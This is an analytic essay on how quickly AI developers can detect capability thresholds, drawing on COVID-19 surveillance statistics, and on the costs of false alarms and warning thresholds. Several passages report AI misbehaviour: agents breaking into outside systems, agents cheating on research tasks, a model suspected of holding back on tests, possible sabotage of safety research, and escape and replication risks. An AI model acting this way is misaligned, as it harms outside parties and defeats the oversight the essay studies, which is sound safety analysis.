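### Why case counts describe the past

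A newly infected person usually notices nothing for several days. Symptoms then appear, the person gets tested, a laboratory processes the sample and somebody reports the result. Many infected people never get tested, so their cases go unreported. The health agency still has to recognise that a rise in reports is an outbreak and not chance.

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) fitted a model to American case and death records in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*. In the preprint, people became contagious an average of 3.6 days after infection and were counted as confirmed cases about nine days after that. A confirmed case therefore recorded an infection from nearly two weeks earlier. If infections were doubling every four days, daily infections would grow about ninefold between the day a patient caught the virus and the day their case was recorded.

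With a growth rate r and a delay D, the outbreak grows during the delay by a factor of

exp(rD)

*Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* estimates that early in Germany's outbreak, each infected person infected 0.41 others a day, while 12% of infected people stopped being infectious each day. The outbreak's growth rate was therefore 0.41 − 0.12 = 0.29 a day. The growth rate of AI copies is likewise the rate at which they are made minus the rate at which they are removed. At 0.29 a day, an outbreak grows about 4.3-fold during a five-day delay. According to a review, *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, the German simulations showed at least a threefold difference in total cases when social distancing began five days earlier or later.

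Case counts can even fall while infections are rising. Pei and colleagues simulated an easing of controls on May 4, 2020, after which each infected person infected 1.5 others on average. Infections rose, but confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks. In the simulations, waiting one more week to bring the controls back led to about 32,000 additional deaths by July 1.

The counts also became less complete as the epidemic grew. Pei and colleagues estimated that testing confirmed 18% of infections on March 15 but less than 10% on March 30. Testing capacity expanded, but infections grew faster. A health agency that relied on confirmed cases alone would have underestimated the size of the outbreak and its growth.

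### How much one or two weeks mattered

Pei and colleagues modelled 3,142 American counties and the commuting between them to estimate the effect of acting earlier. They used reported cases and deaths from February 21 to May 3, 2020 to work out how quickly the virus spread in each county as people began to stay at home. They then reran the model with the same changes in behaviour starting one or two weeks earlier. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* did a similar calculation for England.

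| Place | Fewer confirmed cases if action came 1 week earlier | Fewer if 2 weeks earlier | Growth factor for 1 week | Growth factor for 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56.5% | 89.0% | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| New York area | 83.3% | 97.5% | 6 | 40 |
| England | 74% | 93% | 3.9 | 15 |

Each growth factor is the actual total divided by the total with earlier action. If growth is steady, the factor for two weeks should be the square of the factor for one. England fits this almost exactly, and New York comes close. The American factor for two weeks is well above the square of the one-week factor, 2.3, probably because infections were growing faster in early March than in the middle of the month. American deaths would have fallen by similar percentages, 54% with action one week earlier and 89% with action two weeks earlier.

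These results are less independent than they look, because each model assumes that infections cause further infections. The data mainly supply the growth rates. The simulations also measure a delay in acting rather than a delay in detection. The United States found its first imported case on January 20, weeks before most Americans changed their behaviour. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty, economic worries and public reluctance make early action harder than their simulations assume.

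The damage from a delay depends on how many doublings happen during it. In England, one week was nearly two doublings. If the harm from a missed AI research ability doubled every four months, two doublings would take eight months. With the slower feedback in Burtsev's model, two doublings would take about 18 months at a reproduction number of 3 and nearly five years at 1.5. An AI developer probably has much longer to notice growth than a health agency, but it gets new observations much less often.

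### Sewage as an earlier signal

People infected with SARS-CoV-2 shed the virus in their stool, so a laboratory can find it in sewage whether or not anyone gets tested. Johns Hopkins' *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics* summarises a ten-week study in New Haven, Connecticut. The sewage signal came six to eight days before positive test results became available, but only zero to two days before those patients had given their samples. Most of the lead therefore came from slow test results, and Johns Hopkins notes that the same lead would be unlikely where testing was rapid.

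In a longer French study, *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2*, Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) analysed 345 samples taken over five and a half years at the plant that treats Montpellier's sewage. During the pandemic, the wastewater signal preceded hospital admissions by 8 to 12 days and deaths by up to 30, but the lead changed with the wave, the variant and the vaccination rate. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning of COVID-19 Infection Dynamics* cites leads from about 1 to 28 days across studies.

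Liabeuf and colleagues calculated the lead afterwards, by shifting the sewage curve in time until it best matched the health records. A health agency can't do that in the middle of a new wave, so it can treat a rise in the sewage curve as a warning but can't tell exactly when hospital admissions will rise.

The closest equivalent at an AI company would be a record that doesn't depend on anyone volunteering information, such as how much computing power agents use for research. It would avoid some of the problems of staff surveys, but how far in advance it signals actual acceleration might vary just as much.

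### How long it takes to be sure

A rise in any of these signals may be chance, and collecting enough data to tell takes time. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method for this problem, the cumulative-sum test, originally for factory inspection. It adds up small departures from normal and raises an alarm when the total passes a set threshold.

Suppose a company finishes a model every two months, and each usually scores 2.5 points more than the last. The gains vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The company wants to know whether the usual gain has doubled to 5. After each model it updates a running total:

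Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + gain − 3.75)

Because 3.75 is halfway between the old gain and the new one, the total tends to fall at the old pace and rise at the new one. It can't drop below zero, so a long slow period can't hide a later acceleration. If the next five models gain 5, 3, 7.5, 5 and 6.25 points, the total goes to 1.25, 0.5, 4.25, 5.5 and 8. An alarm set at 2.3 points would go off at the third model, and one set at 7.1 points at the fifth. If the pace had never changed, the lower setting would give a false alarm about once every 10 models and the higher one about once every 100.

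Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms have to be very rare, no method has a much shorter worst-case delay than this one. The expected delay, counted in observations, is then roughly

ln(γ) / I

Here γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, and I is the information per observation, or how strongly a typical observation after the change favours the new pace over the old one. For a shift of d standard deviations, I = d²/2. In the example, doubling the gain is a shift of one standard deviation, so I = 0.5.

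The formula is a large-sample approximation, and it overstates the delay when γ is this small. A standard correction by the statistician David Siegmund gives shorter delays. The last two columns of the table use these corrected delays in the earlier example, where a missed capability starts by doing 1 unit of harm a month.

| Models between false alarms (γ) | Delay by the formula | Corrected delay | Harm if steady | Harm if it doubles every 4 months |
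|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 models, or 9 months | 2.4 models, or 5 months | 5 | 8 |
| 30 | 6.8 models, or 14 months | 4.0 models, or 8 months | 8 | 17 |
| 100 | 9.2 models, or 18 months | 6.1 models, or 12 months | 12 | 41 |

A company that accepts a false alarm every 20 months, instead of about every 17 years, learns of a real change about seven months sooner. The earlier warning reduces the harm by about 60% if the harm is steady and by about 80% if it doubles every four months. The case for a sensitive alarm is therefore stronger when errors compound, though it also depends on the consequences of each false alarm.

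More precise measurement shortens the delay without adding false alarms. If the standard deviation of the gains fell from 2.5 points to 1.25, I would rise from 0.5 to 2. At γ = 100, the formula's delay would then drop from 9.2 models to 2.3.

The real delay could be longer than any of these figures. The calculation assumes that the pace jumps, but AI research could pass Burtsev's dividing line with hardly any visible change in pace. It also assumes that each gain is independent of the last, but if one model gets a lucky score, its gain looks too large and its successor's too small.

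### When the right test doesn't exist

The cumulative-sum test works only on signals the company already measures. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, study what happens when some levels of danger have few tests or none. They place danger on a single scale and assume that each test can detect one level of it. The tester's estimate is the highest level that any test has revealed. They also assume that tests produce no false positives, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

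If tests detect danger at a constant rate of k per unit of the scale, and the model's real level has risen d units past a threshold, the chance that the tester still hasn't noticed is

exp(−kd)

Bova and colleagues compare two testers tracking a real level that rises by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. One tester's detection rate is four times the other's. The better tester notices the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps and the weaker one after 1.5. When the level reaches 10, there is still a chance of just under 10% that the weaker tester has missed the crossing.

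They then suppose that neither tester has many tests for levels above 6, so both detection rates drop to 0.1 there. The better tester now misses the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker one about 40%. Yet the weaker tester's average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because the average includes only the crossings it notices, and it now misses more of those it would previously have noticed late. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly they had caught past crossings could be misled in the same way.

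Bova and colleagues also simulate companies that fund testing well at first and then cut back under competition. The estimates improve for a while, then quickly fall behind as models outgrow the early tests. The years of good results could make people most confident just before the tests stop working. If companies instead spend everything on tests at the threshold, nobody sees models approaching it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level and tests of more severe danger.

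Staff can also ignore a warning that arrives on time. One listed barrier is motivated reasoning, in which staff facing a tight deadline dismiss early warnings as false positives and then look for evidence to justify the dismissal.

The numbers in this model are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues found it too difficult to work out real detection rates from published evaluations. The model has no false positives, so adding tests can only help, but in practice more tests create more chances for a false alarm. It also treats new tests as independent of old ones. Tests that share a fault, such as giving the agent weak tools, would miss a crossing more often than exp(−kd) implies.

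### How far the comparison with epidemics holds

The clearest difference is that AI companies have fewer observations. Montpellier's sewage gave 345 samples in 65 months, while a company that finishes a model every two months would have about 32 results in that time. It could also test unfinished versions, but those results would share many of the same errors.

Epidemiologists also agree much more closely on what they are counting than people who measure AI progress do. A laboratory can rerun a sample with known positive and negative controls, and other laboratories can use the same method. AI has no such standard for "dramatic" acceleration, so an alarm may only start a dispute about definitions, as happened after METR's findings on Anthropic in November 2026.

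Growth may also stop, or never become self-sustaining. If the reproduction number for AI research is below 1, exp(rD) is the wrong formula, and the estimates from COVID-19 would greatly exaggerate the harm from a delay.

An AI system can also affect its monitor more directly than a virus can. COVID-19 weakened surveillance only by spreading faster than laboratories could add tests, whereas a model with a missed capability may help write or repair the tests used to monitor it. If it does, past detection delays would be a poor guide to future ones.

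A health agency that could test everybody every day would have little need to monitor sewage. No agency can do that, but an AI developer can come close with its own models by testing each one before staff use it, reading its logs and running controlled trials. The developer doesn't have to wait, as an agency does, for people to develop symptoms and come forward. Most of the remaining delay comes from how often it tests and how readily it believes the results. Regulators and outside evaluators are much more like health agencies, because they depend on late and incomplete reports.

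## What a false positive costs a developer and its safety research

A developer that readily accepts positive test results will recognise sooner when a model has crossed a capability threshold, but it will also act on more false alarms. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds.

### From a safety case to a pause

The mildest response is to write a safety case. The nearest public example is Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which is just over 100 pages long. For each type of risk, it explains how a model could cause harm, what current models can do and which safeguards are in place. Tighter security takes more work, because engineers have to rebuild systems that researchers use every day. For models over the AI research threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security at roughly the fourth of the research institute RAND's five levels,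 although Anthropic doesn't promise to reach it alone. A company can also limit what its own staff do with the model, or stop training it.

The same finding can therefore place almost no burden on a company or a heavy one. For example, wrongly concluding that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI research threshold would have burdened Anthropic little, because the company was already doing most of what the finding would have required.

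The harm from a false positive can also change while the model stays the same. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic's policy before February 24, 2026 required it to stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The current policy requires a delay only while Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. For a company in a close race, that change greatly reduced the harm from a false positive.

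### What the 2026 pauses cost

In August 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that they had paused some training after their agents broke into outside systems (Nolan 2026). OpenAI also suspected that Astra, an unreleased model, had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Because the pauses followed actual break-ins, they are evidence of the burden that restrictions place on a developer, but not of how often or how badly false alarms add to it.

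Most of the paused work was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks in practice environments and learns from its scores.

| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Longer, until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 |
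| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Until some time in August |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic told reporters that it had used the pause to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments.

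Two weeks is a short time even at the current pace of progress. If the best models gain about 15 ECI points a year, a developer that stopped completely for two weeks would miss out on about 0.6 points, less than the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. OpenAI's halt was only partial, though restarting paused work also takes time.

Permanent restrictions can reduce research output more than a pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. If half of a company's research computing power goes to work that it must monitor in this way, and research output is proportional to computing power, monitoring reduces output by about 9%, or nearly five weeks of research a year. A false positive that keeps this monitoring requirement in place for a year would therefore reduce output by more than twice as much as a two-week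 halt.

A pause can be useful even if no model has crossed a threshold. In April 2026, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month because faults were appearing faster than staff could fix them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during the freeze the company found problems in over 10% of the environments, including tasks that models could cheat on, and put those environments back into use only after fixing them.

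### The case that a developer can recover

The best argument for tolerating false positives is that they mostly waste time, and a company can stop wasting it as soon as it corrects the mistake. It still has its staff, its data and the model. After a false negative, a company may be unable to recover stolen weights or find every escaped copy.

Checking a suspected crossing can be quick. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that on August 7 the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra was over the Critical threshold. OpenAI's framework then required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1 OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the crossing. If the evidence had instead shown that Astra was below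 the threshold, the false alarm would have lasted less than four weeks.

Many false positives also credit a model with a capability that a later model will have. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" in hacking ability, and about seven months later it placed Astra at the next level, "Critical". If it had mistakenly called the February model Critical, it would have built the stronger safeguards about seven months early, but Astra would have needed most of them anyway.

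False positives also harm people outside the company. OpenAI expects Astra's safety checks to stop some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. When Anthropic paused outside hacking tests, independent evaluators temporarily could not study its unreleased models. If a company paused outside tests after a false alarm, it would also stop some of the tests that could reveal the mistake.

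### Safety research that a restriction stops

A restriction may also delay research that would make later models safer. This harm grows as AI does more of that research, because restricting the model's use can then stop the research itself.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel and could read each other's results. An agent would propose a training method, use it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and send the model to a separate program for scoring.

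For each of three to five benchmarks, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap. The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only one. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

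For each of the ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

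The comparison favours the agents because they, unlike the people, could see their results and try again. The agents' best method was also the best of about 150, while there were only about four human ideas per problem. If every method were equally good and scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only about one. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced better ideas.

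A restriction on a company's newest model would not have stopped this work, which used an existing model to train much smaller ones. It could have stopped another experiment in the same study, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a test of the ten behaviours, close to the 72% the released model scored after Anthropic's full safety training. Some problems may also appear first in the newest models, and researchers can't study those by training older ones.

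If each model helps make its successor safer, and the successor is better at this work, a false positive that delays one improvement would also delay every later one, and the harm could compound. But the Sonnet 5 experiment shows only one step of such a process.

In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated several rounds of safety training, each starting from the previous round's model. Across four models, the average success rate of an attack method not covered in training fell from 86% to 31%. But the search procedure stayed the same, so the safer models did not become better safety researchers. Chen and colleagues also expect that safety may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only during tasks that last for days, which makes each experiment slow. The evidence that safety research compounds is therefore even weaker than the evidence that capability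 research does.

### When a restriction costs more than it protects

Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold. If it is, a restriction lasting T months prevents an amount of harm H(T). The company's safety research with the model would have prevented an amount S(T) over the same period, and the restriction stops a share f of that research. Leaving out all other costs, the restriction does more harm than good whenever

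f × S(T) > p × H(T)

Only the right-hand side depends on p, because the company loses the research whether or not its finding is correct.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the missed capability initially causes 1 unit of harm a month and safety research initially prevents half a unit a month. Each amount either stays steady or doubles every four months. A blanket restriction stops all safety research with the model, while a selective one stops only a fifth of it. The table shows the probability of a crossing below which each restriction prevents less harm than the research it stops would have prevented.

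| Harm from the capability | Harm prevented by safety research | Blanket, 6 months | Blanket, 12 months | Selective, 6 months | Selective, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Steady | 28% | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| Doubles | Doubles | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Steady | Doubles | 88% | Over 100% | 18% | 34% |

If the harms from a false positive and a false negative double at the same rate, the length of the restriction makes no difference, and compounding gives the developer no extra reason for caution. If only safety research compounds, a year-long blanket restriction would do more harm than it prevents, even if the developer were certain that the model was over the threshold.

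The starting amounts are invented, but under these assumptions the selective restriction always lowers the break-even probability to a fifth of what it is under a blanket restriction. OpenAI took this selective approach with Astra by moving safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first, although many Astra workloads were still paused on August 18. A company can also use a pause to do more safety work. During its security effort in the spring, Anthropic moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security.

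Exempting safety research is also risky. Anthropic's February Risk Report lists, among its routes to catastrophe, a model that deliberately does poor safety research or sabotages a particular project. If the exempted work still allowed a fifth of the harm, the 10% figures in the table would rise to 12.5%. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed, so a company that exempts such work still needs to monitor it.

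### Rivals and the pause commitment that Anthropic removed

A needless pause could also let a less careful company take the lead. Anthropic gave this reason when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The earlier version committed the company to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In the current version, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

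Some of Anthropic's commitments still apply regardless of what competitors do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the example of the company's existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Other measures that Anthropic once promised to take alone are now recommendations for the whole industry.

Karnofsky (2026) defended the change for Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that there was too little political will to slow AI down as much as safety might require. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others called the change a broken promise and pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stood to gain financially from it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought it more honest to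 drop the commitment openly than to break it quietly later.

The change shows that Anthropic's leaders expected pausing alone to be damaging, but it doesn't show that they were right, and they have a financial reason to overestimate the damage. In the earlier example based on Burtsev's model, a company that suddenly fell two weeks behind would be about one week behind a year later if the reproduction number were 0.56, and about two and a half weeks behind if it were 3. In either case, a short pause would do little lasting damage to a company's position. The initial setback from a six-month pause would be 13 times as large.

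OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in the summer showed that companies can stop some work without having promised to. In April Anthropic had clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought it should, even if its policy didn't require it. But the pauses were short and partial and happened at about the same time, so they are weak evidence of how much a long pause would harm a company that paused alone. Anthropic now supports a coordinated and verifiable way of pacing AI development across the industry. This would remove much of the competitive disadvantage caused by a false positive, because rivals would have to slow down too.

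### False alarms and the temptation to ignore them

A company has a reason to avoid making a finding that it expects to be burdensome. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's old policy had created such "wrong incentives". Anthropic's change to the policy shows that a company can change the consequences of crossing a threshold when it thinks they would be too severe. The change isn't evidence that repeated false alarms lead companies to weaken their thresholds, because Anthropic's stated reasons for it concerned competitors and politics.

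The evidence that staff can dismiss real warnings is more direct. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about faulty RL environments as false positives, which left those environments in training too long. The company didn't say whether earlier false alarms had made the reviewers less careful.

Staff can reasonably trust an alarm less after it has been wrong several times. Suppose they think a test is equally likely to be good, meaning one in five of its alarms is false, or poor, meaning four in five are. At first, they would expect half of its alarms to be true. After three false alarms in a row, they should be about 98% sure the test is poor and give the next alarm about a 21% chance of being true. But if a false negative is nine times as harmful as a false positive, they should still act on any alarm with more than a 10% chance of being true,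 so ignoring the next one would be a mistake.

A company can make this mistake less likely by limiting its response to each alarm. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, they are expected to pause the flagged activity, but the company's other research can continue.

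## Warning thresholds set below the level that triggers safeguards

A developer can limit the burden of a false alarm by responding in two steps. It sets a warning threshold, a lower level of ability that prompts closer testing or preparation, and reserves the expensive safeguards for the capability threshold. The gap between the two thresholds allows both for errors in the test and for the progress AI makes before the next test and while staff prepare the safeguards.

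### A margin for measurement error

Take the earlier hypothetical threshold, a time horizon of 16 hours. If the developer acts only when a model measures 16 hours or more, it will miss a model with a true horizon of exactly 16 hours half the time. To miss that model only 5% of the time, the developer has to act at a lower reading, W. The lowest 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its centre. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview implies a standard deviation of 0.48 in log hours, so

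W = 16 × e^(−1.645 × 0.48) ≈ 7.3 hours

If time horizons double every four months, models reach 7.3 hours about four and a half months before they reach 16 hours. Lowering the warning threshold to reduce misses therefore triggers the alarm earlier, but also causes more false alarms.

| Accepted chance of missing a 16-hour model | Warning level | How long before models reach 16 hours | Chance that a 4-hour model sets off the alarm |
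|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.7 hours | 2.3 months | 2% |
| 10% | 8.6 hours | 3.5 months | 5% |
| 5% | 7.3 hours | 4.6 months | 11% |
| 1% | 5.2 hours | 6.4 months | 29% |

A more precise test needs a smaller margin. With half the standard deviation, the developer could wait for a reading of 10.8 hours and still miss only 5% of 16-hour models. The rates in the last column are probably too high, because METR has more tasks that take a few hours than tasks that take 16. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, implies a standard deviation of about 0.34. With that precision, a 4-hour model would set off the 7.3-hour alarm only about 4% of the time.

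A developer can get the same margin without setting a warning threshold in hours, by acting whenever it cannot rule out with 95% confidence that a model has crossed the level that triggers safeguards. The true horizon could be up to 2.2 times the measured one, so a reading of 7.3 hours could mean a true horizon of 16 hours. OpenAI followed a similar rule in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Under such a rule, a less precise test automatically gets a larger margin.

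A margin like this can make some scoring disputes irrelevant to whether the warning is triggered. METR's estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ only in how they treat cheating, both exceed a 7.3-hour warning threshold. For Claude Opus 4.6, though, METR's alternative methods gave estimates from 5.3 to 14.5 hours, which fall on both sides of that threshold. The margin allows for chance variation in tasks and runs but not for the choice of method, so the developer should choose its method before seeing the result.

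The margin also does not protect against a model that deliberately does badly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology, but outside testers at Sequitur Research found large improvements. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back. The disagreement could have other causes, and two experts also judged the model weak at thinking up threats. But if he is right, the tests could understate the model's ability by any amount, and more tests of the same kind would repeat the error.

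### A margin for progress and preparation

Suppose a model measures just below the warning level. The developer won't test again for T months, and the safeguards then take P months to build. If horizons double every four months, the warning level has to be lower by a further factor:

W = 7.3 × 2^(−(T + P)/4) hours

| Months between tests | Safeguards ready at once | Safeguards take 3 months | Safeguards take 6 months |
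|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 3 | 4.3 hours | 2.6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 6 | 2.6 hours | 1.5 hours | 0.9 hours |

Davidson recommends measuring research progress every two months. Anthropic originally aimed to test its models at least every three months, but lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. The longer interval may well improve each test, but in the example it lowers the warning level from 4.3 hours to 2.6 hours, even if the safeguards are ready immediately.

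If tests are six months apart and preparation takes three months, the warning comes more than 13 months before models reach 16 hours. A developer that responded with full safeguards would keep them in place for most of a year before any model required them. A warning threshold that low makes sense only if the first response imposes little burden.

The time margin is particularly weak when the missed ability is AI research, because that ability may already have changed the pace of progress on which the developer based the margin. In the example with a level of 1.5 hours, horizons take nine months to grow from 1.5 to 7.3 hours. If AI doubles the pace of progress, they take four and a half months, which is less than the wait for the next test.

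Tying tests to progress instead of the calendar helps with part of this problem. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment whenever effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) had grown fourfold, and also after six months of improvements made after the main training. Its 2023 policy had also asked for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. If a company combined the fourfold interval with the sixfold buffer, and effective compute grew ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic uses as an example, it would test about every 7.6 months and have 2.2 months left to prepare. If the pace doubled, growth would be 81-fold a year. Tests would then automatically come every 3.8 months, but only 1.1 months would remain for preparation, and engineers wouldn't necessarily build safeguards any faster.

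Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, calling it an aspiration and arguing that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right size. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Uncertainty about the right size is a reason for a wider margin, or at least a rough one. Under the new policy, Anthropic was to make informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model's abilities, which left the size of the margin to judgement.

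### Warnings based on the pace of research

Davidson's warning at twice the old pace of software progress, below his danger level of three times, goes off when a company makes three years' worth of progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. He chose this long window because a few lucky months are unlikely to set it off. The window also delays the warning considerably. If the pace suddenly rises to s times its old level, the company will have made three years' worth of progress in the latest 18 months only after

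t = 18 / (s − 1) months

The warning would go off 18 months after a jump to double speed and nine months after a jump to triple speed. In the second case, the company would have been at the danger level for all nine months.

The warning can also come too late when the acceleration is smooth. If the pace doubles once a year, the 18-month average reaches double speed when the current pace is already about 3.2 times the old one, roughly a month after it passed the danger level of three times. Davidson allows a shorter window, one year's progress in six months, if AI is highly likely to be the cause. Here that warning comes at about 2.4 times the old pace, four months before the danger level. A company with good evidence that AI is the cause therefore gets five months' more notice than one without it.

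To cover sudden jumps, Davidson adds a test of ability. A company might give the model ten AI research tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them alone could not speed up progress much. Any model that could triple the pace of progress must be unlikely to fail the test, but the test doesn't have to measure the speed-up. Its results are a leading indicator because they can change before research accelerates, whereas the pace of research is a lagging one.

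Anthropic's threshold in version 3.1 uses both kinds of indicator. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The company also meets it if it observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The words "or expects" let the company act before the pace has doubled, and probably explain why Anthropic's November filing and its system card could reach different conclusions.

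The April revision also clarified that the threshold refers to doubled progress in what AI can do. The wording in version 3.0 could also have meant doubled productivity for researchers. At the example rate of ninefold a year, doubled progress means an 81-fold gain in effective compute in one year. Doubling productivity is much easier, and it raises research output by only a third in the earlier example where labour and computing power replace each other poorly (σ = 0.5). Anthropic's staff were reporting productivity gains well above double before the measured pace of progress had doubled, so a productivity threshold would have given an earlier warning. However, it would have relied on self-reports, which have proved unreliable.

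### How developers have worded their thresholds

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each capability it tracks. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open new ones. The company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at either level, and a Critical model also needs them during development. High can therefore act as a warning for Critical, although it already triggers safeguards itself.

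| Design | Lower level and response | Higher level and response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours: more tests and faster preparation of safeguards | Significantly advancing AI development: stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Fully automating entry-level AI research: stronger security and a written case on misaligned goals | Dramatically accelerating effective scaling: a separate set of safeguards |
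| Anthropic, April 2026 | A plausible chance of high-stakes sabotage: an argument that the model will not carry it out | Replacing the whole research staff, or two years' progress in one: extensive logging, security research and outside review |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: safeguards before deployment | Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Davidson, March 2025 | Double speed, or many research tasks done alone: a pause unless protections are in place | Triple speed: the danger that the warning should prevent |

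The 2-to-8-hour checkpoint is close to the warning level calculated above for a 16-hour threshold. Anthropic never tied the checkpoint to such a threshold, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows that the calculated levels are not unusually cautious.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed the lower research threshold, which was the ability to automate entry-level work. In version 3.1, Anthropic wrote that it "may be sensible" to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding responses. Its notes on versions 3.2 and 3.3 list no change to the research threshold, and in September 2026 it was still reporting results against a doubling of the pace.

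The sabotage level partly fills the gap. It applies once people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access and some ability to act alone and hide what they are doing, so that sabotage leading to a later catastrophe is plausible. Anthropic expects this first inside AI companies, where a model could affect how they train and assess its successors. At first, the developer's argument can be fairly simple and rely mostly on what the model can't do. As that gets harder to show, the developer will probably have to add monitoring, access restrictions and evidence about the model's behaviour. The level therefore depends on how the developer uses the model as well as on the model's test scores, and the developer can check that use even when the scores are wrong.

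### What happened when models reached a warning

The replication thresholds became weaker before models had clearly reached them. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company made it only the checkpoint shown in the table. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the original level of ability called for those safeguards. The current list of thresholds does not include replication.

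In April 2025, OpenAI placed autonomous replication among its "research categories", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. Those criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The last criterion is hard to apply to replication because a few copies may be easy to remove, and the harm may become impossible to remedy only after they have spread for months. Considering only whether the harm is irreversible at the start can therefore miss this risk.

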